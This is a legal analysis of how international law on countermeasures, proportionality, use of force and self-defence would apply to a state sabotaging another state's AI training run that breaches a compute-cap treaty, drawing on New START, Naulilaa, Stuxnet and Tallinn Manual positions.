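The clearest use of countermeasures to enforce an arms control treaty concerns New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and provided for inspections, data exchanges and notifications about missiles. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*. Russia then put off a meeting of the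 treaty's joint commission and refused to reschedule it.

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia accused the United States of a material breach and argued that American hostility over Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had signed the treaty, but it promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States rejected the suspension as legally invalid, so in its view Russia was still bound by the treaty and still breaching it.

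The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four measures:

- From 30 March 2023, the United States withheld the detailed data on its nuclear forces that it owed Russia twice a year. In May it published some overall totals voluntarily.
- From 1 June, it stopped notifying Russia of changes in the status and location of missiles and launchers.
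- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused new ones, and withdrew clearance for their aircraft.
- It withheld telemetry, the technical data that missiles transmit during test flights.

The department's justification follows the Commission's conditions closely. It called the measures proportionate and reversible, said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, and said it had told Russia about them in advance and offered to reverse them. The United States also kept to the treaty's central limits and continued to notify Russia of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from the 1980s. The telemetry decision hardly needed to be justified as a countermeasure because, by the department's own account, the treaty required an exchange only for a number of launches agreed by both sides, and Russia had refused to meet to set that number.

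National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave a second reason, that Russia should not benefit from a treaty it refused to obey. *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (Bugos, 2023) also quotes his hope that the measures would show Russia the benefits of returning to full compliance. Only that hope matches the purpose Article 49 allows, although taking away a benefit can also give the other side a reason to comply.

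The measures did not work. A State Department official told reporters that in talks shortly before 2 June, Russia "refused to change their current course". Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, along with the obligations that the United States had been trying to enforce.

New START is good evidence that a party may answer a breach of an arms control treaty with countermeasures and still observe the treaty's main limits. Under an AI agreement, State A could similarly withhold information from State B while continuing to obey the cap. New START is much weaker evidence for sabotage. The United States stopped performing some of its own obligations but entered no Russian system and damaged nothing, so it could have undone all four measures by resuming the exchanges and issuing visas. It also began the first measure more than seven months after Russia refused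 the inspection, and the company could have completed its run seven times in that period.

The American method would also be harder to use in an agreement with forty parties. New START had only two, so the United States could withhold data and turn away inspectors without affecting anyone but Russia. If State A stopped reporting its chips to a common inspectorate, it would break its obligations to the 38 parties that had done nothing wrong, and State B's breach would not excuse that. State A also could not shut out the inspectors as a countermeasure. The Commission notes that action against officials of an international organisation violates a duty owed to the organisation, which would have committed no breach.

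## How much damage is proportionate?

A countermeasure that meets every other condition is still unlawful if it does too much harm. Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires it to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. Rule 23 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the same requirement to cyber countermeasures. A state that exceeds this limit is responsible for its own breach, even though the other state broke the law first.

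To judge whether a countermeasure is proportionate, State A has to compare the harm it does with the injury that State B has already caused. "Proportionate" has different meanings in other areas of law. In self-defence, a state may use the force it needs to stop an attack. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage, so in wartime the military value of State B's chips would be a reason for destroying them.

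To judge whether a countermeasure is proportionate, the International Law Commission considers the losses, how serious the breach was, how important an interest the broken rule protects, and the rights of both the injured and the responsible state. It chose the word "commensurate" because an older formula, which ruled out only measures clearly out of proportion, might leave too much room for abuse.

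### Three cases

In October 1914, when Germany and Portugal were not yet at war, an official and two officers from German South West Africa (now Namibia) rode to the Portuguese fort of Naulila in Angola. They had come to the border to arrange supplies and mail for their colony, but their interpreter spoke poor Portuguese and the talks broke down. When the Germans tried to leave, a Portuguese lieutenant seized the official's bridle. The official aimed a rifle at him, and the lieutenant ordered his men to fire. All three Germans died. Over the next two months, German troops destroyed several Portuguese forts and posts, ending with Naulila.

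Germany defended the attacks as reprisals, the older term for countermeasures, which could then include force. The arbitrators rejected this defence in their 1928 Naulilaa award, printed in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929). They found that a misunderstanding, not a breach by Portugal, had caused the deaths, and that Germany had never demanded redress. They added that six attacks were in any case plainly out of proportion to one incident, so they did not need to decide whether a reprisal must roughly match the offence. The UN Charter has since outlawed armed reprisals of any size.

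The dispute between France and the United States over air services was much milder. According to the award in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), Pan American World Airways planned six flights a week from the American West Coast to Paris, with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. France objected to the change. On 3 May 1978, French police surrounded one of the planes at Orly airport, and its captain had to fly back to London with the passengers still on board. The United States then ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France kept Pan Am out.

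The day before the order was due to start, the two governments agreed to arbitrate, so it never took effect. In a non-binding opinion, the tribunal found that the American measure was not clearly disproportionate, although it might have cost the French airline more than Pan Am had lost. The tribunal also considered the "questions of principle", since the United States had built its air transport policy on similar agreements with many other countries. It admitted that its assessment was very approximate. One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, accepted the method but had serious doubts about the result.

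State A could use this reasoning to argue that a forbidden training run does harm beyond its immediate effects. If one violation goes unanswered, other parties may doubt that the cap will be enforced.

The Danube case helps State B. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in a 1977 treaty to build and operate a system of dams together. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989. Czechoslovakia had already spent heavily and its power plant was nearly finished, so it built a substitute on its own territory. In October 1992 it dammed the river and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water into a canal that fed the plant.

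The International Court of Justice (1997) accepted that Hungary had broken the treaty and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. The court still held the diversion disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Hungarian bank. Hungary had agreed to a diversion in the treaty, but only as part of a joint project with shared benefits. Hungary did not forfeit its basic right to the river by breaking the treaty. The court's press release, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), records that each side had to compensate the other.

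State B could make a similar argument about its chips. It had no right to let this training run continue, but it kept the right to let the company use the chips for work that the agreement allows. At the assumed speed, 10,000 chips could finish a run just below the cap about every three days, or roughly 125 a year. The comparison with the Danube is imperfect, because the chips are not a shared resource and State A would not be taking them for its own use. But the court did not decide the case by comparing the two sides' financial losses, so showing that State B's violation was worth more money would not be enough to justify a measure that took away all lawful use of the chips.

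### Can the need for compliance justify more harm?

Suppose the company finds a way around a pause and State B refuses to step in. State A might argue that it may now disable the chips because nothing milder will work. Dias reports that the United States, Ireland and Japan have taken the view that a countermeasure may be more serious than the original breach if compliance requires it. Denmark and the Tallinn experts seem to agree. Austria went further in 1992, suggesting that necessity was the "true criterion" for preventing punitive measures.

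The International Law Commission took the opposite view in its commentary, which requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury even if a larger one would be more likely to work. Dias agrees, and notes that the materials the Tallinn experts cited do not support their reading. The Commission's view is also more sensible. If necessity set the limit, a violator's repeated refusals to comply could justify unlimited harm, because each one would make a harsher measure necessary.

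State B's refusal would still matter under the Commission's approach, because a government that knowingly protects a forbidden run commits a graver breach than one that a company has deceived. State A could therefore respond more strongly. Repeated violations would also strengthen State A's case.

Chen and colleagues' Chinese co-authors would judge a measure more by whether it restores the legal relationship between the two states than by whether the harms are equal. They also point out that the same act can affect two countries very differently. A state with millions of AI chips would hardly notice losing 10,000 for ten days, but a state with only one large cluster might have to stop most of its AI work.

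### What is the injury if nothing has gone wrong?

On day 10 the company has a partly trained model that has harmed nobody. A breach does not require damage, but the European members of the same group think the lack of physical damage may affect what is proportionate. State A therefore needs to explain what it has lost, and it could give at least three answers.

**Lost assurance.** State A accepted the cap in return for a promise that others would respect it, and it can no longer rely on that promise. State B would favour this answer because it supports only a modest response, and a cautious court might too. The United States responded similarly under New START when it withheld information after Russia refused inspections. State A could justify a pause that lasts until inspectors have examined the site, because their findings would restore some of the lost assurance. Destroying the company's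 equipment would be much harder to justify, because it would not reveal whether State B had other hidden sites.

**The violator's advantage.** Damage could be proportionate to the advantage the company has gained by doing work that its law-abiding competitors abroad have had to forgo. State A's military planners would probably favour this answer, especially if State B were their main rival. It also fits the air services award, which describes the aim of countermeasures as restoring equality between the parties. The advantage is easy to measure in time, since the company started the run without reporting it ten days ago and the run passed the cap about seven days ago.

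This measure is imperfect. The other parties are still respecting the cap, so they will not use a ten-day pause to train a comparable model, and the company will still have a model that exceeds the cap. State A could reasonably maintain the pause for longer than ten days if State B did nothing to end the violation.

The response could be weighed against **the danger that the agreement was meant to avert**. A party that joined because it feared human extinction would say that State B has exposed everyone to that risk. This approach probably fits *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft would allow action that is "necessary and proportionate to prevent" such development, so a party would compare its response with the danger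 ahead rather than with an injury already suffered.

This third answer could justify almost anything. Suppose State A believes that the run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. Compared with that, the loss of 10,000 chips would look trivial, and so would an attack that killed a few hundred people. If State A put the chance at one in a thousand, the expected loss would be eight million lives. No court could check either estimate, and State A would have an incentive to choose a high one.

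Article 51 sets one limit because it refers to an injury that State A has "suffered", and a future catastrophe is not yet an injury. The danger of catastrophe can still make the breach more serious, since the Commission considers the importance of the interest that the rule protects. State A could therefore cite the danger to support a somewhat stronger response to an injury it has already suffered, but not as a substitute for that injury.

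State A would also have to show that this run made the danger worse. By day 10 the company has used slightly less computation than DeepSeek-R1 probably needed, and that model has been public since January 2025. State A could reply that newer training methods produce more capable models with the same computation, and that the parties set a low cap because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. That uncertainty is a good reason to have a cap, but it does not show that every run above the cap threatens catastrophe.

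A countermeasure may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, however great the danger. Caution also makes practical sense, because if State A could justify its countermeasures by a future catastrophe alone, a low-lying island state could use the same argument to justify wrecking the power stations of a country that breached a climate treaty.

The violator's advantage is the best starting point of the three. State A can estimate it from the evidence, and a court could compare it with the delay that State A causes. The danger can then support a larger response, particularly if the run is far above the cap or State B has deliberately hidden it.

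### Comparing the four options

At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the MIRI draft, disabling all 10,000 would cost the company about $310 million.

If the chips have a useful life of four years, each day of use is worth about $212,000. A ten-day pause therefore costs about $2.1 million in lost use, while disabling the chips costs almost 150 times as much. These figures leave out staff, electricity and lost sales, but those would have to be very large to make up the difference.

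Disabling the chips also causes a much longer delay. If the company needs six months to replace them, it loses about 180 days, 18 times its ten-day head start. If export controls prevent it from buying replacements, it may never recover.

Erasing the work done so far takes away about as much computing time as the pause does. The loss also grows with the violation, because a company that has done more forbidden work loses more. State B could object that the first 10^24 FLOP were within the cap, although the company broke the reporting rules to use them.

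The table assumes that State A acts on day 10 and that the effects stay within the training project.

| Option | Approximate loss to the company | If the injury is lost assurance | If it is the violator's advantage | If the danger adds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day pause | $2.1 million in chip use | Probably proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate |
| Loss of the work so far | $2.1 million in chip use | Doubtful | Probably proportionate | Proportionate |
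| Permanent disabling of the chips | $310 million | Disproportionate | Probably disproportionate | Arguable in an extreme case |
| Missile strike | Up to $310 million in chips, plus buildings and possibly lives | Unlawful force | Unlawful force | Unlawful force |

State A's best argument for disabling the chips is that a finished model could be worth far more than $310 million, in money or in military power. But the company does not have a finished model on day 10, and State A can stop it from getting one by pausing the run. The argument would be stronger if State B had already allowed the company to restart after two earlier pauses. Even then, State A would do better to disable only enough chips to make the run impractical, leaving the rest for lawful work.

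### Hospitals and other customers

These estimates are less reliable if State A does not know what else depends on the company's site. Dias warns that cyber operations can easily spread to unintended targets, and argues that a state using one as a countermeasure should take greater precautions and consider the possible consequences well in advance.

The Naulilaa affair shows how far the consequences of a reprisal can spread. According to Jakob Zollmann's history *Naulila 1914. World War I in Angola and International Law*, African forces led by the Kwanyama king Mandume took advantage of Portugal's defeat to drive its troops out of southern Angola. Portugal sent an army in 1915 and occupied all the Kwanyama lands. It later claimed compensation from Germany for the costs of the uprising as well as for the forts. According to the summary printed with it in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne*,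 the award limits compensation mainly to direct damage, but allows some for indirect damage where further harm was to be expected.

Suppose State A sees a 5% chance that its pause will also cause a one-day shutdown of a records system used by twenty hospitals. The expected loss is a poor guide here. It equals only one day at one hospital, which sounds small beside a forbidden training run, but a shutdown would affect all twenty hospitals at once and patients may die. State A also could not call the result unforeseeable, since it had estimated the chance beforehand.

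However, a court should not judge State A entirely with hindsight. Dias would assess proportionality in light of the injured state's circumstances when it acted. If State A had good reason to believe that the hospitals used a separate system, an unexpected failure would not necessarily make the pause disproportionate. This standard is more lenient than the rule on mistakes about the breach itself, where good faith is no defence.

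The uncertainty is another reason to prefer a pause, because State A can lift it as soon as a hospital reports trouble. It cannot do the same after disabling the chips. If State A cannot confine even a pause to the training run, it may have to choose a countermeasure that does not affect the site, such as freezing State B's assets.

The MIRI draft would reduce the problem by having parties try to keep AI chips away from unrelated computers. That would help at declared sites, but a company carrying out a forbidden run might hide its chips in an ordinary data centre. Separation would also not protect a hospital whose diagnostic software runs on the AI chips themselves.

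Under the same draft, parties must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of countermeasures has no exception for mission requirements. If State A can stop the run only by shutting down systems that keep patients alive, it cannot justify doing so as a countermeasure.

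## When does sabotage become a use of force?

Article 50(1)(a) of the Articles on State Responsibility rules out forcible countermeasures, even proportionate ones. If State A's sabotage amounts to force, State A cannot justify it as a countermeasure, even if State B's breach was flagrant and the sabotage did little damage.

Whether sabotage counts as a use of force matters more to State A than to State B. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* analyses an imaginary cyberattack on a power grid and concludes that a victim acting alone can respond to a use of force short of an armed attack only in the ways it could respond to any other breach. State B could therefore leave the question open and complain only that State A had violated its sovereignty. State A has to settle the question before it acts, because its legal excuse depends on the answer.

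### What the Charter prohibits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Customary law extends the ban to states outside the UN. The ban applies only between states, but private ownership of the chips does not exempt State A, because the chips are on State B's territory.

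The UN Charter bans the use of force but does not define it. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban to economic coercion, and governments again declined to do so when they negotiated the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the ban applies whatever weapons a state uses. A cyber operation can therefore be a use of force, but only if it resembles armed force more than economic pressure.

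The test differs from proportionality because the kind of harm matters as well as the amount. State A would not be using force if it froze $10 billion of State B's assets, but it probably would be if it wrecked a $20 million cooling plant.

Under the Nicaragua judgment of 1986, a state can use force without sending its own troops. The court held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contra rebels, but not merely by funding them, although the funding was unlawful intervention. The first group of Tallinn experts reasoned from this that a state would use force if it gave an organised group malicious software and the training to attack another state with it. On that reasoning, State A would also use force if it equipped dissidents in State B to wreck the data centre.

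The judgment also used the phrase "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack, which permits self-defence, from a "mere frontier incident". The Tallinn Manual 2.0 borrows the phrase for the lower threshold of a use of force. Under its Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

### Eight factors

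The comparison is easy if a cyber operation derails a train, and much harder if it leaves a training run in ruins and every machine intact. For the harder cases, the experts listed eight factors that make governments more likely to see force:

- **Severity:** the operation harms people or property, or affects critical national interests.
- **Immediacy:** the effects come quickly, leaving little time for a peaceful solution.
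- **Directness:** few other causes stand between the operation and the harm.
- **Invasiveness:** the operation penetrates a system that its owner meant to keep secure.
- **Measurability:** the victim can count the damage.
- **Military character:** the operation has a connection with military activity.
- **State involvement:** a government clearly took part.
- **Presumptive legality:** the operation does not resemble conduct that international law generally leaves alone, such as espionage, propaganda or economic pressure.

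The experts stressed that the list is a prediction of how governments will react, not a legal test. It gives State A limited guidance, because a ten-day pause and the permanent disabling of 10,000 chips would both be quick, direct, invasive, easy to count and the work of a state. The two differ mainly in severity, which the experts considered the most important factor. They thought that physical harm to people or property, unless trivial, was enough by itself to make an operation a use of force, and that mere inconvenience never was.

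Measurability is an odd factor to apply to secret sabotage. If State A corrupts a company's training data and the company never works out why its model performs poorly, governments are less likely to call the operation a use of force, but only because they know less about it. A court that later learned the facts would have no reason to count the concealment in State A's favor.

### Where governments agree and disagree

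CCDCOE's *Use of force*, which collects national positions from 2012 to 2023, describes an emerging consensus that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, physical damage, injury or death. The African Union's common position (2024) uses much the same test. According to ComplexDiscovery, Kasper and Veersalu's survey of NATO allies at the beginning of 2026 found that every published position on force is based on effects rather than means.

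Several governments add that the damage must be serious. The United States refers to "significant destruction" and Estonia to "serious damage", while Poland gives the example of permanent and significant damage to a power plant. State A would probably not be using force if it broke a single fan.

Governments disagree about whether an operation that causes no physical harm can be a use of force. Israel and the United States tie force most closely to physical harm. Israel's test is whether a state would expect the operation to cause physical damage, injury or death, though it accepts that state practice may justify reconsidering non-physical effects. The United States asks whether the physical consequences resemble those of a bomb or a missile.

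Other governments would also consider loss of function. Ireland said in 2023 that an operation could be a use of force if it significantly impaired critical infrastructure, even without damaging it. The African Union gives the example of an operation that "permanently disables critical infrastructure or civilian objects". Italy calls the question controversial but thinks modern societies' reliance on computers could justify a wider definition.

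A few states go further and look beyond physical damage. The Netherlands does not rule out treating an operation as force if its financial or economic impact is very serious. Norway would consider treating digital sabotage of a banking system as force if it caused widespread economic effects and destabilisation. France accepts that an operation without physical effects may be force, for example if it enters military systems to weaken French defences. ComplexDiscovery reports that many NATO allies would take severe non-physical harm into account, including economic harm.

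These wider views are still tentative. Most of the statements say only that such an operation "may" be force or that the government cannot rule it out. As of 2022, CCDCOE found little state practice to support the claim that force now includes non-destructive operations against critical infrastructure, and no victim of such an operation had called it force.

### From corrupted data to a missile strike

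The table applies these views to six kinds of sabotage. The groups overlap, because governments in the second and third columns also treat serious physical damage as force.

| Effect | Physical harm is the test (Israel, United States) | Loss of function may be enough (African Union, Ireland) | Severe economic harm may be enough (Netherlands, Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
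| Loss of the run | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Chips disabled for good | Yes if they suffer physical damage, otherwise disputed | Probably for the African Union; for Ireland, if they are critical infrastructure | Probably |
| Serious damage to cooling or power equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regional blackout with no physical damage | Doubtful, unless people are hurt | Possibly for Ireland, doubtful for the African Union if temporary | Possibly |
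| Missile strike | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Corrupted data** is the safest case for State A, and Corn and Jensen defend it as lawful in their summary for the Lieber Institute. But the Tallinn experts would count all reasonably foreseeable consequences, and their example is people falling ill after a cyber operation against a water purification plant. If State A knew that State B planned to use the model to control trains, and corrupted it in a way likely to cause a collision, the operation could be a use of force. The danger is much smaller if the company only wants to sell a chatbot.

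**Loss of the run** destroys data but does not damage the machines. State B could make only a weak argument that the partly trained model was itself a civilian object, which would bring its destruction within the African Union's example. ComplexDiscovery reports that NATO allies have not settled whether data can be an "object" even in the law of armed conflict, where the question has received more attention. The company's loss of ten days' computing, about $2.1 million in chip use, is also far too small to destabilise an economy.

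**Disabling the chips for good** divides the schools most sharply. If the chips are physically damaged, all the schools would probably see a use of force, since $310 million of ruined equipment is not trivial. But the chips might look intact and never work again. A lawyer who insists on physical damage could then deny that State A had used force, even though the company would still have to scrap the machines. The African Union's approach makes more sense here, because the owner loses the use of the chip whether or not anything inside it is visibly broken. Ireland's position would depend on whether an AI data centre is critical infrastructure, and State B would probably argue that it is.

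**Cooling and power equipment** is a clearer case because it is ordinary industrial machinery, and destroying it by computer has much the same result as destroying it with explosives. State A might choose this target to spare the expensive chips, but that would weaken its legal position because the damage would be physical, even if repairs cost a small fraction of $310 million.

A regional blackout affects far more people than a broken cooling plant, but it is harder to classify. In Scenario 03, tens of thousands of households lose electricity, many of them for days, but nothing breaks and nobody is injured. CCDCOE doubts that this is force under current law, but Norway lists digital sabotage of a power grid among the operations that could be.

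State B could strengthen its case by comparing the blackout to a blockade. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of ports, which can cut off supplies without destroying anything. But the definition refers to a blockade by armed forces, and Brazil warns that direct analogies between the listed acts and cyber operations may be difficult. State B would not need the analogy if hospital patients died, because their deaths would be a foreseeable result of cutting the power.

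**A missile strike** is force on every view, even if it hits an empty building at night.

The model's purpose could change some of these answers. The African Union and Poland both treat deactivating a missile defence system as a possible use of force, even if the system is not damaged. If the company's chips also helped to run State B's air defences, even a ten-day pause could qualify. State A would need to know what else the chips were doing, including whether hospitals relied on them.

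A cautious government lawyer would advise State A to stop short of permanently disabling chips. A pause that affects only the training run, or the loss of the work so far, is very unlikely to count as force on any of the three views. State A could find lawyers to defend permanently disabling chips without visible damage, but its whole excuse would then depend on one side of an unsettled legal argument.

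### Stuxnet

The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that by outside estimates ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations* (Schmitt and Johnson, 2021) dates the wider operation to between 2006 and 2010, calls it the best-known physically destructive cyber operation, and notes that reports attribute it to the United States and Israel.

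The first group of Tallinn experts treated Stuxnet as a clear use of force. Some thought it had also reached the higher threshold of an armed attack, unless the states behind it could justify it as self-defence against a future attack. Jensen notes that the second edition of the Tallinn Manual took most of its material on peace and security from the first.

Corn and Jensen observe that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force but that no state has said so. Brazil said in 2021 that no state was generally understood to have accused another of breaching the ban on force through a cyberattack.

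This silence does not show that governments think such sabotage is lawful. A government that accuses another of using force comes under pressure to respond in kind, and Iran may not have wanted to reveal how badly its plant was damaged. The states suspected of the operation had no reason to raise the subject. Still, because states stayed silent, the experts' conclusion lacks the supporting state practice that would make it settled law.

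Stuxnet, like the disabling of State B's chips, was sabotage of specialised equipment that is expensive and hard to replace, meant to delay a programme that other states considered unlawful. By December 2006 the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, so a state behind Stuxnet could have argued that it was responding to a breach. Neither suspected state publicly made that argument. If the experts were right that Stuxnet was a use of force, the argument would have failed anyway, because countermeasures may not involve force. State A's argument would fail for the same reason if it physically wrecked the chips.

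### Threats to destroy a data centre

Article 2(4) also prohibits threats, which matters because State A has to call on State B to comply before taking countermeasures. The Tallinn experts consider a threat unlawful if carrying it out would be an unlawful use of force. State A may warn on day 10 that it will take countermeasures. But if it threatens to blow up the data centre unless the run stops, the threat itself breaks the law, even if the company stops the run and State A never attacks.

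State A can build the means to attack data centres without making a threat. The experts required a threat to be communicated in some way, so acquiring a capability was not enough, but it was a threat if a leader announced that the state would use that capability against a particular country. Finland similarly asks whether a threat is sufficiently precise and directed against another state.

A party to the AI agreement might therefore make an unlawful threat by announcing a standing policy of destroying any data centre that exceeded the cap. If it named no country, it could say that the policy was too general to be a threat. That defence would weaken once State B was the only state known to be over the cap. The experts could not agree whether a state makes an unlawful threat if it plainly cannot carry it out, or plainly does not intend to.

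### Could a countermeasure involve limited force?

A minority of lawyers would allow some forcible countermeasures. The view goes back to Judge Bruno Simma's separate opinion in the 2003 Oil Platforms case, in which the court rejected the American claim that attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf were self-defence. Simma thought that a state facing hostile military action too minor to be an armed attack could still respond with limited and proportionate military measures. A minority of the first Tallinn group agreed, though all the experts accepted that a countermeasure could not amount to an armed attack.

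The view is attractive because it fills a gap. Zweifach (2012), in *Plugging the Gap*, draws attention to a little-noticed point in Judge Jennings's dissent in the Nicaragua case. The Charter's drafters expected the UN to use force on behalf of injured states, and Jennings thought it dangerous to define self-defence narrowly when that part of the design was "totally missing". A state could suffer minor attacks with no right to fight back and no prospect of the UN doing so for it.

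In *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures*, Corn and Jensen (2018) argue that the limits on countermeasures are so strict, compared with those on self-defence, that states have an incentive to exaggerate hostile cyber acts and respond more aggressively. They would relax the limits on acting in advance, for another state, without notice and against non-state groups. They argue that more freedom to use milder measures would give states less reason to use force, and they do not call for forcible countermeasures.

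The majority view has much stronger authority behind it. The General Assembly proclaimed in its 1970 declaration on friendly relations that states have a duty to refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use ...". The International Law Commission also relies on the Corfu Channel and Nicaragua judgments and on seven Security Council resolutions from 1956 to 2000. One of them, from April 1964, condemned reprisals after British aircraft attacked a fort in Yemen. Many states and lawyers also regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, which no countermeasure may breach.

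The majority view also has a practical reason behind it. If State A is wrong about the breach and has only paused the chips, it can release them and pay for the lost time, whereas a mistaken air strike could start a war.

State A could not rely on Simma's argument even if it were correct. His argument covers forcible responses to lesser uses of force, such as an attack on a single ship. Neither a company that trains a model above the cap nor a government that fails to stop it has attacked anyone. To justify even a small forcible response, State A would have to extend Simma's minority view to breaches that involve no force, which would make armed reprisals for broken treaties lawful again.

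### Force and armed attack

If State A's sabotage is a use of force, State B may respond with force only if the sabotage is also an armed attack. Under the Nicaragua judgment, only "the most grave" uses of force are armed attacks. Below that level, State B can demand reparation, take countermeasures of its own or go to the Security Council.

Most governments that have addressed the point accept this distinction, but the threshold is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) states that there are no internationally accepted criteria for deciding when a cyberattack is equivalent to an armed attack. The African Union would consider how long the operation lasted, what and where the targets were, which weapons the attacker used and how much damage they did. France is less likely to treat an operation as an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible.

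For physical destruction, the gap between a use of force and an armed attack may be narrow. According to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, most commentators count only grave uses of force as armed attacks, but they typically include those that kill or injure people or damage or destroy property. On that approach, destroying 10,000 chips could be both a use of force and an armed attack. On the French view, State B would have a weaker case if the company could replace the chips within weeks.

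State A would gain little by spreading the damage over several nights. If it disabled 2,000 chips on each of five nights, the Tallinn experts would let State B add the incidents together, because they were related and State A carried out all of them. The experts would also let State B add up incidents carried out by several parties to the agreement acting in concert.

The United States has long argued that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, and it denies any gap between a use of force and an armed attack. In its 2021 position, it wrote "use of force / armed attack" as if the two were one idea. ComplexDiscovery reports that in April 2024 Visek acknowledged that many other states distinguish them. On the American view, necessity and proportionality still limit the response, so a minor use of force does not justify a major war.

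This position would suit the United States if it were State B, because it could consider a military response as soon as a rival physically wrecked an American company's chips. But if the United States were State A, the same position would give State B a right to use force in response to sabotage serious enough to count as force, provided that force was still necessary by the time State B discovered who was responsible.

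## Can self-defence or necessity justify what countermeasures cannot?

State A cannot rely on countermeasures if it wants to use force, if State B has not yet broken an obligation, or if State B never joined the AI agreement. Self-defence and necessity do not depend on a broken treaty, so either might apply in some of these cases. Self-defence can excuse force, but only in response to an armed attack. Necessity can excuse sabotage against a state that has done nothing wrong, but it probably cannot excuse force.

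### How early may a state defend itself?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. The defending state must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has done what is needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) describes the right as a "holding action" until the Council takes over.

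Article 51 does not mention attacks that have yet to begin. Lawyers who think a state may act earlier usually rely on the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed an American-owned ship carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The International Law Commission thinks the incident was really about necessity, because the law on force was quite different then, but governments still quote Webster's words as a test for self-defence.

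Other lawyers reject any right to strike first. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) holds that a state acting without the Security Council must wait for an actual armed attack.

Rule 73 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 allows self-defence against an imminent attack. Most of the manual's experts considered an attack imminent when the attacker is clearly committed to it and the victim is in its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively. That window could come well before the attack. But the experts rejected preventive strikes against a state that lacks the means to attack or has not decided to, even if it is openly hostile.

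The table applies each reading to the running example and to a more serious case, in which State B has a finished model and has decided to attack State A with it.

| Reading of self-defence | Forbidden run on day 10 | Finished model and a decision to attack |
|---|---|---|
| An attack must have begun | No | Not until the attack begins |
| *Caroline*: no time left to deliberate | No | Only just before the attack |
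| Last window of opportunity | Not without evidence that State B is committed to attacking | Yes, if State A could not defend itself later |
| Preventive: a rival may become able to attack | Yes, if the model seems dangerous enough | Yes |

### Is training a dangerous model an armed attack?

State A needs to invoke self-defence only if its sabotage amounts to force, such as physically wrecking the chips or firing a missile at the data centre. Some supporters of an AI agreement want that option, including Scher and colleagues, whose notes to their draft describe narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort.

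State A's best case depends on what a finished model could do. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals, and might even undermine their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use that power peacefully. If this is right, State A's last chance to defend itself comes while the model is still in training. The paper concludes that a bid for such dominance could be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it can be proportionate self-defence.

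The Charter's test, however, is an "armed attack", not an "act of war", and training a model is not an armed attack. State A would be harmed only if the company finished a model with the feared abilities and State B's government obtained it and decided to use it. None of this has happened by day 10. Corn and Jensen, in their summary for the Lieber Institute, likewise rule out self-defence against China's AI development.

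State A might also be wrong to think it could not defend itself later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes fears that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, but notes that some analysts are less worried. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that dozens of warheads might survive even a sophisticated attempt to disable them.

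The argument would also have justified the United States bombing the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, and it would justify any frightened government bombing American data centres today. Current law does not permit attacks on that basis.

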